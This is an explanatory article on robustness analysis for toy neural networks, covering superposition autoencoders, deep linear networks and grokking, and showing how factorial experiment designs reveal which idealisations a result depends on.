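# Robustness analysis of toy neural networks: finding the idealisations a result depends on

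## Toy networks, their idealisations and what it means for one to be load-bearing

A toy network is a small neural network that researchers train on synthetic or simplified data to learn about larger ones. Any neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the result. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A toy network may have a few dozen weights, and the researcher chose the quantities for it to represent, whereas a large language model has billions of weights and nobody has a full list of the quantities it represents.

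To get this clarity, researchers make idealisations, which are assumptions they know or suspect to be false of the larger systems. They may assume that the inputs are statistically independent, have two layers share one weight matrix, or choose an activation function because it makes the algebra easy. When such a network does something interesting, the cause may be the mechanism under study or one of these idealisations. Robustness analysis means varying a model's assumptions and checking whether its result persists.

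### Three toy networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n features, the quantities that the network must represent. Each feature is non-zero with probability p, independently of the others, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. When p is small the features are sparse. The network compresses x into m numbers, h = Wx, with m smaller than n, and reconstructs the input as

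x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. The weights are tied, which means the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's matrix W. The loss is the squared error, which counts errors more heavily on features the researcher has marked as important.

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction along which the network stores feature i. If the directions of features i and j overlap, feature j adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ to the readout of feature i whenever j is active. The sum of these contributions is called interference. When features are dense, the trained network stores the m most important ones along orthogonal directions and drops the rest. As features become sparser, it stores more than m of them along overlapping directions. This is called superposition.

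A case with two equally important features, one dimension and biases fixed at zero shows why. The weights W = [1, 0] keep one feature and drop the other. The average loss is then p/3, because the dropped feature is active with probability p and its square averages 1/3 when active. The weights W = [1, −1] store the two features in opposite directions. If only the first is active, the raw readouts are x₁ and −x₁, and ReLU turns the second into zero, which is correct. Errors arise only when both features are active, with probability p², and the average loss is p²/3. At p = 0.1 this is a tenth of the loss from dropping a feature, and at p = 1 the two losses are equal. Without the ReLU, the opposed weights give a loss of 2p/3, which is worse than dropping a feature at any p. Elhage and colleagues explain that superposition never helps in the linear version, whatever the sparsity.

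They also found that the stored directions form regular shapes. For example, five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, form a pentagon. But they thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy network.

A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with no activation function between them, y = W_L…W₂W₁x. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is nonlinear because the update to each matrix depends on the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for special starting weights and for whitened inputs, which are inputs transformed so that their covariance matrix is the identity. In these solutions, the network learns the strongest relationship between inputs and outputs first and weaker ones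 later, often with a long plateau before a rapid improvement. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, still count deep linear networks among the field's basic solvable cases, and note that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones.

The remaining network learns modular addition, which adds a and b but starts again from zero on reaching the modulus P. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on part of the answer table for operations of this kind. Accuracy on the unseen part sometimes jumped from chance to near perfect long after the network had fitted its training data, an effect they named grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer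 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for a modulus of 113, using weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalised to the others after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network gets its answers. It turns a and b into sines and cosines at five main frequencies and combines them using the identities for the sine and cosine of a sum. It scores each candidate answer c by adding up the terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each frequency k. Every term peaks when c is the right answer, and the terms largely cancel for other values of c.

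### Levins's problem and Weisberg's four steps

Population biologists faced this difficulty with such models decades earlier. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, observed that one can always doubt whether a result depends on a model's essentials or on the details of its simplifications. He compared models with maps. Everyone knows that distance on a map represents distance on the ground and that the colours are arbitrary, but it is often unclear which parts of a mathematical model are arbitrary.

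One of his examples is the claim that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. It follows from the standard equation for a population x in an environment that can support K individuals,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K.

A high r in this equation speeds the rise towards K from below, but it also speeds the crash towards K from above, which the growth rate was not meant to represent. Levins noted that adding one term for outside predation, −qx, can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − q/r), which increases with r. His remedy, which he summarised as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", was to study the same problem with several models that share a core biological assumption but differ in their simplifications, and to accept the results on which they agree.

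Levins left the procedure vague. The philosopher Michael Weisberg spelled it out in a paper that the journal *Philosophy of Science* published in 2006. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, the preprint of that paper, divides the work into four steps:

1. Examine a varied group of models and find a result that they all give.
2. Find the structure that the models share and that produces the result.
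3. Interpret the mathematics as a description of real things, and state the claim as a conditional: other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow.
4. Probe the conditional by varying the situation further, to learn what defeats it.

Weisberg's worked example is a pair of equations for predators and prey. Let r be the growth rate of the prey, d the death rate of the predators, and b the rate at which captured prey become new predators. The ratio of average predators to average prey is then rb/d. A general pesticide lowers r and raises d, so the ratio falls and the prey gain relative to their predators, a result called the Volterra principle. Weisberg then added a ceiling on the prey population. This removes the endless oscillations that the original equations predict, but the Volterra principle still holds. It also holds when there is a limit on how much each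 predator can eat. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, also recovered it from simulations that track individual animals.

For the superposition autoencoder, the conditional might be that, other things being equal, a network will store more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse and a nonlinear readout can filter out small interference. This leaves out tied weights, the uniform distribution and the independence of the features on the assumption that they do not matter, which step four tests.

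Philosophers disagree about how much more credible a result becomes when it survives changes to a model's assumptions. Failures to reproduce the result are useful either way because they can expose an unnoticed assumption that it depended on, as Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis*.

### What "load-bearing" means

An idealisation is load-bearing if replacing it with a plausible alternative makes the target result fail, given the other assumptions. The target result is the claim under test, stated as a measurement with a threshold that the researcher fixes before the runs. For example, "the network groks" is too vague to test, but it could be restated as "at least nine runs in ten exceed 95% test accuracy within 50,000 epochs".

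An assumption is load-bearing only relative to a particular result. In Weisberg's equations, the endless oscillations depend on the assumption that prey can multiply without limit, but the Volterra principle does not. In the autoencoder, an assumption could matter a great deal for the pentagon and hardly at all for whether superposition occurs.

Whether an idealisation counts as load-bearing also depends on what replaces it. Superposition disappears if the ReLU is removed and nothing is put in its place. This is a good control because it shows that the result depends on having some nonlinearity. It does not show that ReLU is load-bearing in the sense used here, because a network with no activation function is not a plausible stand-in for a real one. Testing whether ReLU in particular matters requires replacing it with another nonlinearity that real networks use. Similarly, a finding that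 an idealisation is not load-bearing covers only the alternatives that somebody tried.

Weight decay shows how much the other assumptions can matter. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a constraint in training that discourages memorising. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that a two-layer network also failed to generalise when weight decay was absent or too small. Yet the opening example in Power and colleagues' paper used no weight decay. That network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table and ran for about a million steps, with very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000. Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000 steps. The two setups also differ in depth, task and share of data, so comparing the papers cannot show which difference lets the network generalise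 without weight decay.

The learning rate, the size of each training step, is also one of the other assumptions. Power and colleagues had to keep it within a range of about one order of magnitude for their networks to generalise. A variant that keeps the baseline's learning rate may therefore fail only because that rate doesn't suit it, so researchers usually retune, choosing such settings afresh for each variant.

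### When two assumptions each suffice

Suppose that either of two assumptions, A or B, is enough to produce a result. Removing just one doesn't change the result, because the other is still there. A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, and will miss that removing both would change the result.

This happens in practice. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 under all sixteen combinations of four settings, with ten runs of each. The settings were projection, which rescales the network's internal vectors to length one after each operation; readout normalisation, which fixes the length of each row of the output weights; weight decay; and a tenfold multiplier on the outputs. They counted a run as grokking if test accuracy passed 95% within 50,000 epochs. The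 table compares the logic with their counts for the four combinations with both projection and the multiplier on.

| A: readout normalisation | B: weight decay | Result if A or B suffices | Runs that grokked (Hampton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | holds | 10 of 10 |
| off | on | holds | 10 of 10 |
| on | off | holds | 10 of 10 |
| off | off | fails | 0 of 10 |

Starting from the top row, neither normalisation nor weight decay is load-bearing by itself, and only removing both shows that the network needed at least one of them. Starting from the second row, where normalisation is already off, weight decay is load-bearing, because switching it off reduces grokking from ten runs in ten to none. Whether an assumption is load-bearing can therefore depend on the starting setup, even when the alternative and the target result stay the same.

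Something similar is likely in deep linear networks. Simon and colleagues list small initial weights, greater depth, noisier training batches and an explicit penalty on large weights as factors that each strengthen stage-like learning. A factor that strengthens the effect may not be enough to produce it alone. Still, if one removes a factor and the stages remain, that factor may have been contributing to them.

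### Vanishing, changing in size, changing in mechanism

A result can fail in several ways. In the linear autoencoder, superposition vanishes. More often, the result persists but changes in size. In the Hampton experiments with weight decay on, runs without projection took on average 8 to 37 times as many epochs to pass 95% as matched runs with it, counting only runs that reached that mark. In the most extreme pair, the mean was 660 epochs with projection and 24,680 without, and all ten runs succeeded in both conditions. Whether projection is load-bearing in that pair depends on the claim being tested, since runs can pass 95% within 50,000 epochs without it but need it to do so in under 5,000 epochs on average.

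A slow result can also look like no result if the experiment ends too early. With weight decay on and the other three settings off, two runs in ten reached the threshold, at an average of 44,100 epochs, shortly before the experiment ended. The other eight might have reached it at 60,000 epochs or never. The same doubt applies to the zero in the table, and the million-step run of Power and colleagues is a reason to take it seriously.

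Sometimes grokking vanishes because the network learns more easily. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, training and test performance improve together, so the network still learns addition but without the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on algorithmic tasks and induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. Anyone stating a target result about grokking therefore has to specify whether it concerns the delay or the eventual generalisation. Hampton and colleagues' criterion records when test accuracy passes 95%, but not how far it lagged behind training accuracy.

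A change in mechanism is harder to notice because the headline number may stay the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that the number of frequencies used by simple one-layer networks without attention is half the modulus, rounded down (56 for a modulus of 113). One-layer transformers use far fewer, and changing the training settings leads networks to learn different circuits for the same task.

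Test accuracy alone would not reveal a change in mechanism, so a claim about mechanism needs its own measurement. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five main frequencies from the network's outputs, performance fell to chance. When they deleted nearly everything else instead, the loss dropped by 70%. If a variant reaches full accuracy but fails when cut down to its five strongest frequencies, the claim that such networks learn modular addition still holds under the changed assumption, but the claim that they do it with a handful of frequencies does not.

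## Writing down the result and listing its idealisations

The claim that networks use superposition is too loose for an experiment to refute, because it doesn't specify how many features the network has to store or how accurately they must be recoverable. For the superposition autoencoder, the claim splits into three target results. The most general is that the network recovers more features than it has dimensions. A narrower one is that equally important features form regular polygons and similar shapes. The narrowest is that features begin to share dimensions at a particular sparsity and importance. Each result needs its own measure and threshold.

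### Counting recovered features

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a direction that overlaps with another's, and a decoder must recover each feature to within a chosen tolerance. They score the recovery of feature i by

R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i).

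A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the feature's average. A set with fewer features than dimensions can meet both conditions, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also defines a packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet the conditions together, divided by the number of dimensions m. A packing degree above 1 means that the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

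The score depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through an example with two independent features that are always 0 or 1, stored in one dimension with the opposed weights W = [1, −1]. A ReLU decoder, which errs only when both features are active, scores R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder scores 1/2, however rare the features are. A researcher who checked a variant only with a linear readout could therefore wrongly conclude that the features had gone. The natural choice for this target result is to score the network's own output, because that is what training improves.

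A testable version might use 2m features, each active 5% of the time, and require at least 1.5m of them to reach R² = 0.9 in nine out of ten runs. A network that gives each stored feature its own dimension recovers m features, and one that stores them all in opposite pairs recovers 2m, so the threshold is halfway between the two.

### What the size of the weights misses

Elhage and colleagues used a quicker way to count stored features, ‖W‖²_F, the sum of the squared weights. A feature's direction usually has length close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it drops it, so the sum is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing the number of dimensions, m, by this sum gives the dimensions per feature, D* = m/‖W‖²_F. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, they found that D* stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over ranges of sparsity instead of falling smoothly. The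 plateau at 1/2 comes from pairs of features that point in opposite directions and share a dimension.

This count can be wrong in either direction. In the pentagon, the network learns slightly negative biases that cut off small positive interference, and its weight vectors grow longer than 1 to compensate, so the count overstates the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add that multiplying the weights by a constant changes the count arbitrarily. This matters when comparing variants, because a new activation function or a penalty on large weights can change the typical length of a stored direction.

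When features are correlated, the sum of squares ‖W‖²_F can undercount the features a network represents. If the features are so correlated that the data vary along only m directions, a linear network can reconstruct all of them. Prieto and colleagues show that ‖W‖²_F then equals m, however many features there are. D* is therefore 1, which looks like no superposition, although the packing degree is above 1. The sum of squares is a useful quick check, but the R² count should be used to decide whether the result holds.

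Neither measure works directly when nobody knows the true features. Bereska and colleagues estimate features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They compute the entropy H of the estimated features' shares of the total activity and use e^H as the effective number of features. On 100 toy networks, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the true weights. The sum of squares, applied to the autoencoder's weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, where the expected range was 1 to 4.

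### Testing for regular shapes

For the geometry, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. It is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has Dᵢ = 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, a corner of a triangle 2/3 and a corner of a pentagon 2/5. Unlike the sum of squares, Dᵢ does not change if all the weights grow by the same factor.

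Each shape gives these fractions, but other arrangements can give them too. Five unit vectors in a plane also have Dᵢ = 2/5 each if three form an equilateral triangle and the other two are perpendicular to each other. A stricter threshold for the pentagon would require neighbouring directions to be 67 to 77 degrees apart. Dᵢ also does not show whether the network can recover a feature. The weights [1, −1] and [1/√2, 1/√2] both give Dᵢ = 1/2, but in the second pair both features point the same way, so the network cannot tell which one is active.

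The researcher must also specify which runs count towards the target result. Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional networks hard to train, and got clean pentagons by fitting each network several times and keeping the solution with the lowest loss. If a researcher keeps the best of twenty runs for the baseline but averages the runs of a variant, the pentagon may seem to depend on the assumption changed in the variant, when the difference comes from how the runs were selected.

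### Locating the boundary

The boundary is the most delicate of the three results. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, with active values uniform between 0 and 1, opposed weights beat dropping a feature at every p below 1. But Tom McGrath described another solution for dense features in a comment published with the original paper and discussed by Shi and colleagues. Both directions align near [1/√2, 1/√2], and the network outputs half the sum of the two features as its estimate of each. The average loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is always lower than the loss from dropping a feature. Opposed weights have a loss of p²/3, so they beat this solution only when p is below 4/7.

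If active features always equal 1 instead, the two losses become p − p² and 2p², and the boundary moves to p = 1/3. Sparse features still share the dimension, but a claim that the lowest-loss solution switches between p = 0.55 and p = 0.60 fails under this new distribution of values.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived a boundary for a different toy network. Its neurons square their inputs, and it has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. Here sharing depends on the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its variance, for features with mean zero. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises with sparsity. Features share dimensions only if k is above 3, and then only at intermediate importance. For N features and D neurons, with all features but one equally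 important, the odd one gets a dimension to itself once its importance relative to the others reaches

(k − 1)(N − 1) / [(k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1)].

With six features, three neurons and k = 10, this is about 1.9.

Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern as Elhage and colleagues, in which the network represents very important features in their own dimensions, does not represent very unimportant ones, and represents some of the rest in shared dimensions. The exact boundaries differ, and so does the geometry, since Scherlis and colleagues' features form one large, loosely ordered group instead of the small polygons that Elhage and colleagues found. Reporting only whether "superposition" survived the change of network would leave out these differences.

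### The inventory

The next step is to list every assumption in the baseline, including choices that seem too ordinary to mention. The table lists these for the superposition autoencoder. Elhage and colleagues explain many of their choices, and the rest are matters of convention or convenience.

| Part | Default | Plausible alternatives | Reason for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | More features than dimensions | Equal numbers, as a control | Real networks have many more useful features to represent than neurons |
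| Data | Features are rarely active | Dense features, as a control | Most features of the world are absent from most inputs |
| Data | All features equally sparse | A few common features and many rare ones | Fewer variables to track |
| Data | Independent features | Features that occur in groups; words in real text | Easier to reason about |
| Data | Active values uniform from 0 to 1 | Always 1; exponential; positive and negative | Arbitrary |
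| Architecture | Tied weights | A separately trained decoder | No ambiguity about which direction represents a feature |
| Architecture | ReLU at the output | GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU common in language models | Real networks apply an activation function when they compute with features |
| Architecture | No activation function in the narrow layer | ReLU there too | Resembles word embeddings, whose axes have no special meaning |
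| Architecture | Trainable biases | Biases fixed at zero | The network can output the average of a dropped feature and remove small interference |
| Loss | Squared error, weighted by importance | Absolute error; error on a later task | Some features matter more than others; squared error is conventional |
| Optimiser | One gradient-based method | Another method; added weight decay | Convention |
| Initialisation | Random weights at one scale | Other scales; starting from a rival solution | Convention |
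| Measurement | Best of several runs | All runs | Training often stops at worse solutions |
| Measurement | Known features | Features estimated from the network's activity | Exact checks are possible |

Software defaults belong on the list too. For example, PyTorch's AdamW optimiser applies weight decay unless the user turns it off. Even a careful list will miss some assumptions, and a later section traces a result to one of them.

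### Sorting the assumptions

The rows don't all need equally hard testing, because a failure means different things in different rows. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of assumption by their role in a model. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism, and the modeller hopes they are true. In the autoencoder, these are sparsity, the shortage of dimensions and a readout that can filter out interference. Galilean assumptions remove a factor that probably matters so that the mechanism can operate undisturbed. For example, assuming independence removes correlations. Tractability assumptions, such as the uniform distribution, only make the problem solvable or convenient, and the modeller hopes they make no difference.

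On this view, a failure casts doubt on the explanation only when it follows a change to a tractability assumption, because it then suggests that the result is an artefact. For example, superposition disappearing when features become dense supports the explanation, but it would be a problem if superposition disappeared when feature values were drawn from an exponential distribution instead of a uniform one.

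One of their examples from economics shows why it is useful to grade target results. Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region assumes that part of every shipped good is lost in transit, so the model doesn't need to include a transport industry. Later economists gave the model linear transport costs and a different description of consumer preferences. Industry still clustered under the same broad conditions, but temporary shocks no longer had permanent effects on its location.

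Using a ReLU involves two assumptions, and it is better to list them in separate rows. The first, that the network has a nonlinearity, is substantial, while the second, that the nonlinearity has this exact form, is mostly a convenience. Kuorikoski and colleagues also accept that an assumption may change category once the results are in. For example, a modeller who classed independence as a harmless simplification might later find that the network relies partly on correlations to recover its features.

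Changes can also be classified by kind. Weisberg and Reisman distinguish parameter, structural and representational robustness. Changing p or the number of features is a parameter change. Elhage and colleagues report that the number of features hardly matters once it is much larger than m, and that doubling m doubles the number of features learned. Untying the weights is a structural change because it alters how the parts of the network depend on one another. A representational change means studying the same question in another kind of model. For example, if all features are equally important, their directions have unit length, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time, the autoencoder's problem becomes a version of the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how points that repel each other spread out over a sphere. A researcher can study this version without training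 a network.

Parameter changes are the easiest to make, but they leave most of the listed idealisations in place. Houkes and Vaesen warn in *Robust!* that the choice of a family of models limits what comparing its members can show. If every variant has tied weights and squared error, their agreement is no evidence that the result would hold without either one.

*On the Robustness of Economic Models* (Guala and Salanti, 2002) distinguishes three kinds of change to a model: changes to its explicit idealisations, to background conditions (the factors it omits), and to the causal mechanism. The autoencoder has no noise in its narrow layer and no later layers that use the features, so these omissions need their own list. The mechanism changes when a different process gives the same result. For example, a network that recovers more than m features by exploiting correlations would pass the R² test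 above, but not because its ReLU filters out interference. Guala and Salanti note that at most one mechanism can be the true explanation of a given case, and that it is important to know which one when intervening.

### Choosing what to put in place of an assumption

Some alternatives bring the toy network closer to the systems it is meant to explain. Prieto and colleagues kept the autoencoder but replaced its synthetic inputs with text from Wikipedia. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The correlations come from real language, but the features are known exactly, so the R² test still works.

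Tractability assumptions often have no realistic version. For instance, nobody knows the true distribution of feature values in a language model. Kuorikoski and colleagues observe that modellers then substitute another assumption that is unrealistic in a different way. Two sensible substitutes for the uniform distribution would be values that are always 1 and values with a long tail, since these depart from it in opposite directions.

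Other alternatives should be ones that could break the suspected mechanism. The opposed weights work because a negative readout can only be interference, which the ReLU removes. If features can be negative, a negative readout may instead be a real feature value. With W = [1, −1], a first feature of −0.5 alone and a second feature of 0.5 alone both put −0.5 in the narrow layer, so no decoder can tell them apart. This test also has to replace the ReLU output, which could not reproduce a negative feature even if each feature had its own dimension.

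Features that are active together can make the same mechanism fail. Shi and colleagues give the example of three feature directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A ReLU decoder recovers any single non-negative feature perfectly, but three equally active features cancel to zero, the same as an empty input. The researcher should retrain the network on data with co-active features instead of only testing the old weights, because the target result is about whether training can find any arrangement that works, and the triangle is only one candidate.

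## Choosing the runs: one change at a time or every combination

The inventory for the superposition autoencoder lists twelve assumptions, not counting the two rows about measurement. If each has a single alternative, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Training each combination from ten seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights) would take 40,960 runs. Changing one assumption at a time would take 130 runs, but that design would have missed the joint effect of weight decay and readout normalisation on grokking.

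### Five designs and their costs

The table gives the number of runs for k assumptions with two settings each and n seeds per combination.

| Design | Runs | k = 4, n = 10 | k = 8, n = 10 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | (k + 1)n | 50 | 90 | Effects that need two or more changes |
| Ladder of cumulative changes | (k + 1)n | 50 | 90 | What a change would do at another point in the order |
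| Full factorial | 2ᵏn | 160 | 2,560 | Settings other than the chosen two |
| Fractional factorial | 2ᵏn divided by 2, 4, 8 and so on | 80 for a half | 320 for an eighth | Which of several effects caused a difference |
| Random sample of N combinations | Nn | 80 for N = 8 | 320 for N = 32 | Combinations not drawn; which setting mattered |

The statistician George Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, uses rabbits to illustrate the weakness of varying one factor at a time. An empty hutch produces no young, and neither does a hutch with only a doe or only a buck. A one-at-a-time study stops there and never tries the doe and buck together, which produce eight young. Box also describes a factorial experiment at the bearing manufacturer SKF, where changing the heat treatment and the fit of the outer ring together made bearings last five times as long. He suspects that engineers had missed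 this for decades because they varied one factor at a time.

A one-at-a-time study covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of assumptions grows. With ten two-way choices, it covers 11 of 1,024. Saltelli (2016) makes the same point geometrically for settings that vary continuously. If ten settings span a ten-dimensional cube, the runs all lie inside the largest ball that fits in it, and this ball fills only 0.25% of the cube. That wouldn't matter if the effects added up, because the researcher could then predict the untested combinations from the tested ones. But *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review, found that modellers used one-at-a-time designs in fields where few models were demonstrably linear.

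### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a change is the average result with the change minus the average result without it, taken over the settings of the other assumptions. Two changes interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Write M₁₀ for the result with only the first change, M₀₁ for only the second, M₁₁ for both and M₀₀ for neither. The interaction is

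(M₁₁ − M₀₁) − (M₁₀ − M₀₀) = M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀.

For the rabbits this is 8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 8. The main effect of adding a doe is 4, although adding one actually produces either 0 or 8 rabbits.

The grokking experiments of Hampton and colleagues are a less extreme example. The table shows the average number of epochs their networks took to pass 95% test accuracy with both weight decay and the tenfold output multiplier on. All forty runs passed that threshold.

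| | No projection | Projection | Epochs saved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No readout normalisation | 21,900 | 2,760 | 19,140 | 7.9 |
| Readout normalisation | 9,420 | 820 | 8,600 | 11.5 |

The main effect of projection is 1,790 − 15,660 = −13,870 epochs. The interaction is 820 − 2,760 − 9,420 + 21,900 = 10,540 epochs, so the two changes together save 10,540 fewer epochs than the sum of their separate savings. The pattern reverses in ratios. Projection alone speeds up grokking 7.9 times and normalisation alone 2.3 times, which would multiply to 18, but together they speed it up 27 times. Whether the two changes help or hinder each other therefore depends on the scale, and the researcher should fix the scale along with the threshold. Box points out that no change of scale would remove the interaction between the rabbits.

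### All sixteen combinations

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) used projection to remove the delay before generalisation on modular addition. The fastest version changed five things at once: it added projection, readout normalisation, the multiplier and an initialisation containing sines and cosines, and it dropped weight decay. To explain Yildirim's result, Hampton and colleagues left out the special initialisation and varied the other four. Each entry gives the number of runs that passed 95% and the average epoch at which they did.

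| Weight decay | Readout normalisation | Multiplier | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | off | 2 of 10; 44,100 | 10 of 10; 4,500 |
| on | off | on | 10 of 10; 21,900 | 10 of 10; 2,760 |
| on | on | off | 10 of 10; 24,680 | 10 of 10; 660 |
| on | on | on | 10 of 10; 9,420 | 10 of 10; 820 |
| off | off | off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| off | off | on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
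| off | on | off | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10; 911 |
| off | on | on | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10; 1,240 |

In the four pairs with weight decay on, projection speeds up grokking 8 to 37 times. With both weight decay and readout normalisation off, no run succeeds, with or without projection. Yildirim reports that all the networks with projection needed readout normalisation to train stably. The table suggests that this need depends on weight decay, since with weight decay on, all twenty runs that use projection without normalisation succeed.

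Nine of the sixteen combinations grok reliably, if that means in at least nine runs out of ten. These are the combinations with weight decay and at least one of the other three changes, and those with both projection and normalisation.

Projection adds 8, 9 and 10 successes in three of the eight matched pairs and none in the other five. Its main effect on the counts is the average over all eight, 3.4 extra successes in ten, but no pair shows an effect of that size. We need the difference within a single pair to tell whether the result depends on an assumption, so we can't use the main effect for this.

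### What the cheaper designs would have concluded

The same sixteen results show what a researcher would have found with fewer runs. The findings of a one-at-a-time study would have depended on its baseline. In the next table, the last four columns give the number of successes out of ten after switching the named setting.

| Baseline | Successes at baseline | Projection | Normalisation | Multiplier | Weight decay |
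|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Only weight decay on | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All on except weight decay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| All four on | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the researcher started with all four changes off and turned on one at a time, they would conclude that no single change makes grokking reliable. If they started with only weight decay on, adding any one of the other three would appear to be enough. With everything on except weight decay, removing either projection or normalisation makes grokking unreliable. With all four on, grokking stays reliable whichever one is removed.

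One safeguard is to also run the network with every assumption changed at once, which takes only n more runs. With all four assumptions on at the start, these runs would have exposed the problem, because no single removal matters but removing all four leaves no successes. The extra runs would not show which changes interact.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a ladder as a way of dividing a total gain among a system's components. The division depends on the order of the changes. If a researcher starts with only weight decay on and adds the multiplier first, successes rise from two to ten, so the multiplier looks important. If projection and normalisation come first, adding the multiplier moves the average from 660 to 820 epochs, so the multiplier looks useless. If the researcher removes weight decay first, then adds projection, the multiplier and finally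 normalisation, there are no successes until the last step, so the whole gain is attributed to normalisation.

A half-fraction keeps the eight combinations with an even number of settings on. Each setting is on in four combinations and off in four, so a researcher can still calculate main effects. However, some effects become indistinguishable, which statisticians call aliasing. Here, the interaction between projection and normalisation is aliased with the one between the multiplier and weight decay, and the main effect of the multiplier is aliased with the three-way interaction among the other settings. NIST's *Completely randomized designs*, from a statistics handbook by the US standards institute, classes such a design as resolution IV, which means that main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but two-way interactions are aliased with each other. *Auto-Configuring Scientific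 Simulators* (2026) uses this eight-combination design to compare four components of a coding agent.

The usual justification for fractions fails badly here because projection, normalisation and weight decay have a large three-way interaction. That justification, given in *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015), is that main effects and two-way interactions tend to matter most. But the interaction between projection and normalisation, averaged over the multiplier, is +9.5 successes in ten without weight decay and −4 with it. In the full factorial, the multiplier adds 1.1 successes on average, whereas it appears to remove 2.25 in the half-fraction and add 4.5 in the opposite half. Counts of runs that pass a threshold are prone to such interactions, because several changes may each be enough to pass it, or none may be enough alone.

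Fractional designs work better with more factors and a measure that changes smoothly. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) tested five settings for training small language models, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. This half-fraction has resolution V, so no main effect or two-way interaction is aliased with another. Chavarro Polania also drew combinations at random and found good ones, but the draws did not show which settings made them good.

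With random sampling, the number of runs does not have to rise with k. If a result fails only under one particular combination of three settings, each random draw has a one in eight chance of including it, however many other settings vary. Twenty draws would miss it about 7% of the time. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding out whether a result ever fails, and a small factorial can then find the cause.

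### What projection changes besides geometry

Even the full factorial leaves the effect of projection ambiguous. The network scores each answer by multiplying the final internal vector by a row of output weights. Projection rescales that vector to length one, so it also changes the size of the scores, which affects the loss and therefore the training.

When projection and normalisation are on and the multiplier is off, every score lies between −1 and 1. The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. With 113 possible answers, the correct one can therefore get a probability of at most e/(e + 112/e), or about 6%. The network can still rank it first and reach full accuracy, but its loss cannot approach zero. Without projection, the network could lower the loss by making the final vector longer.

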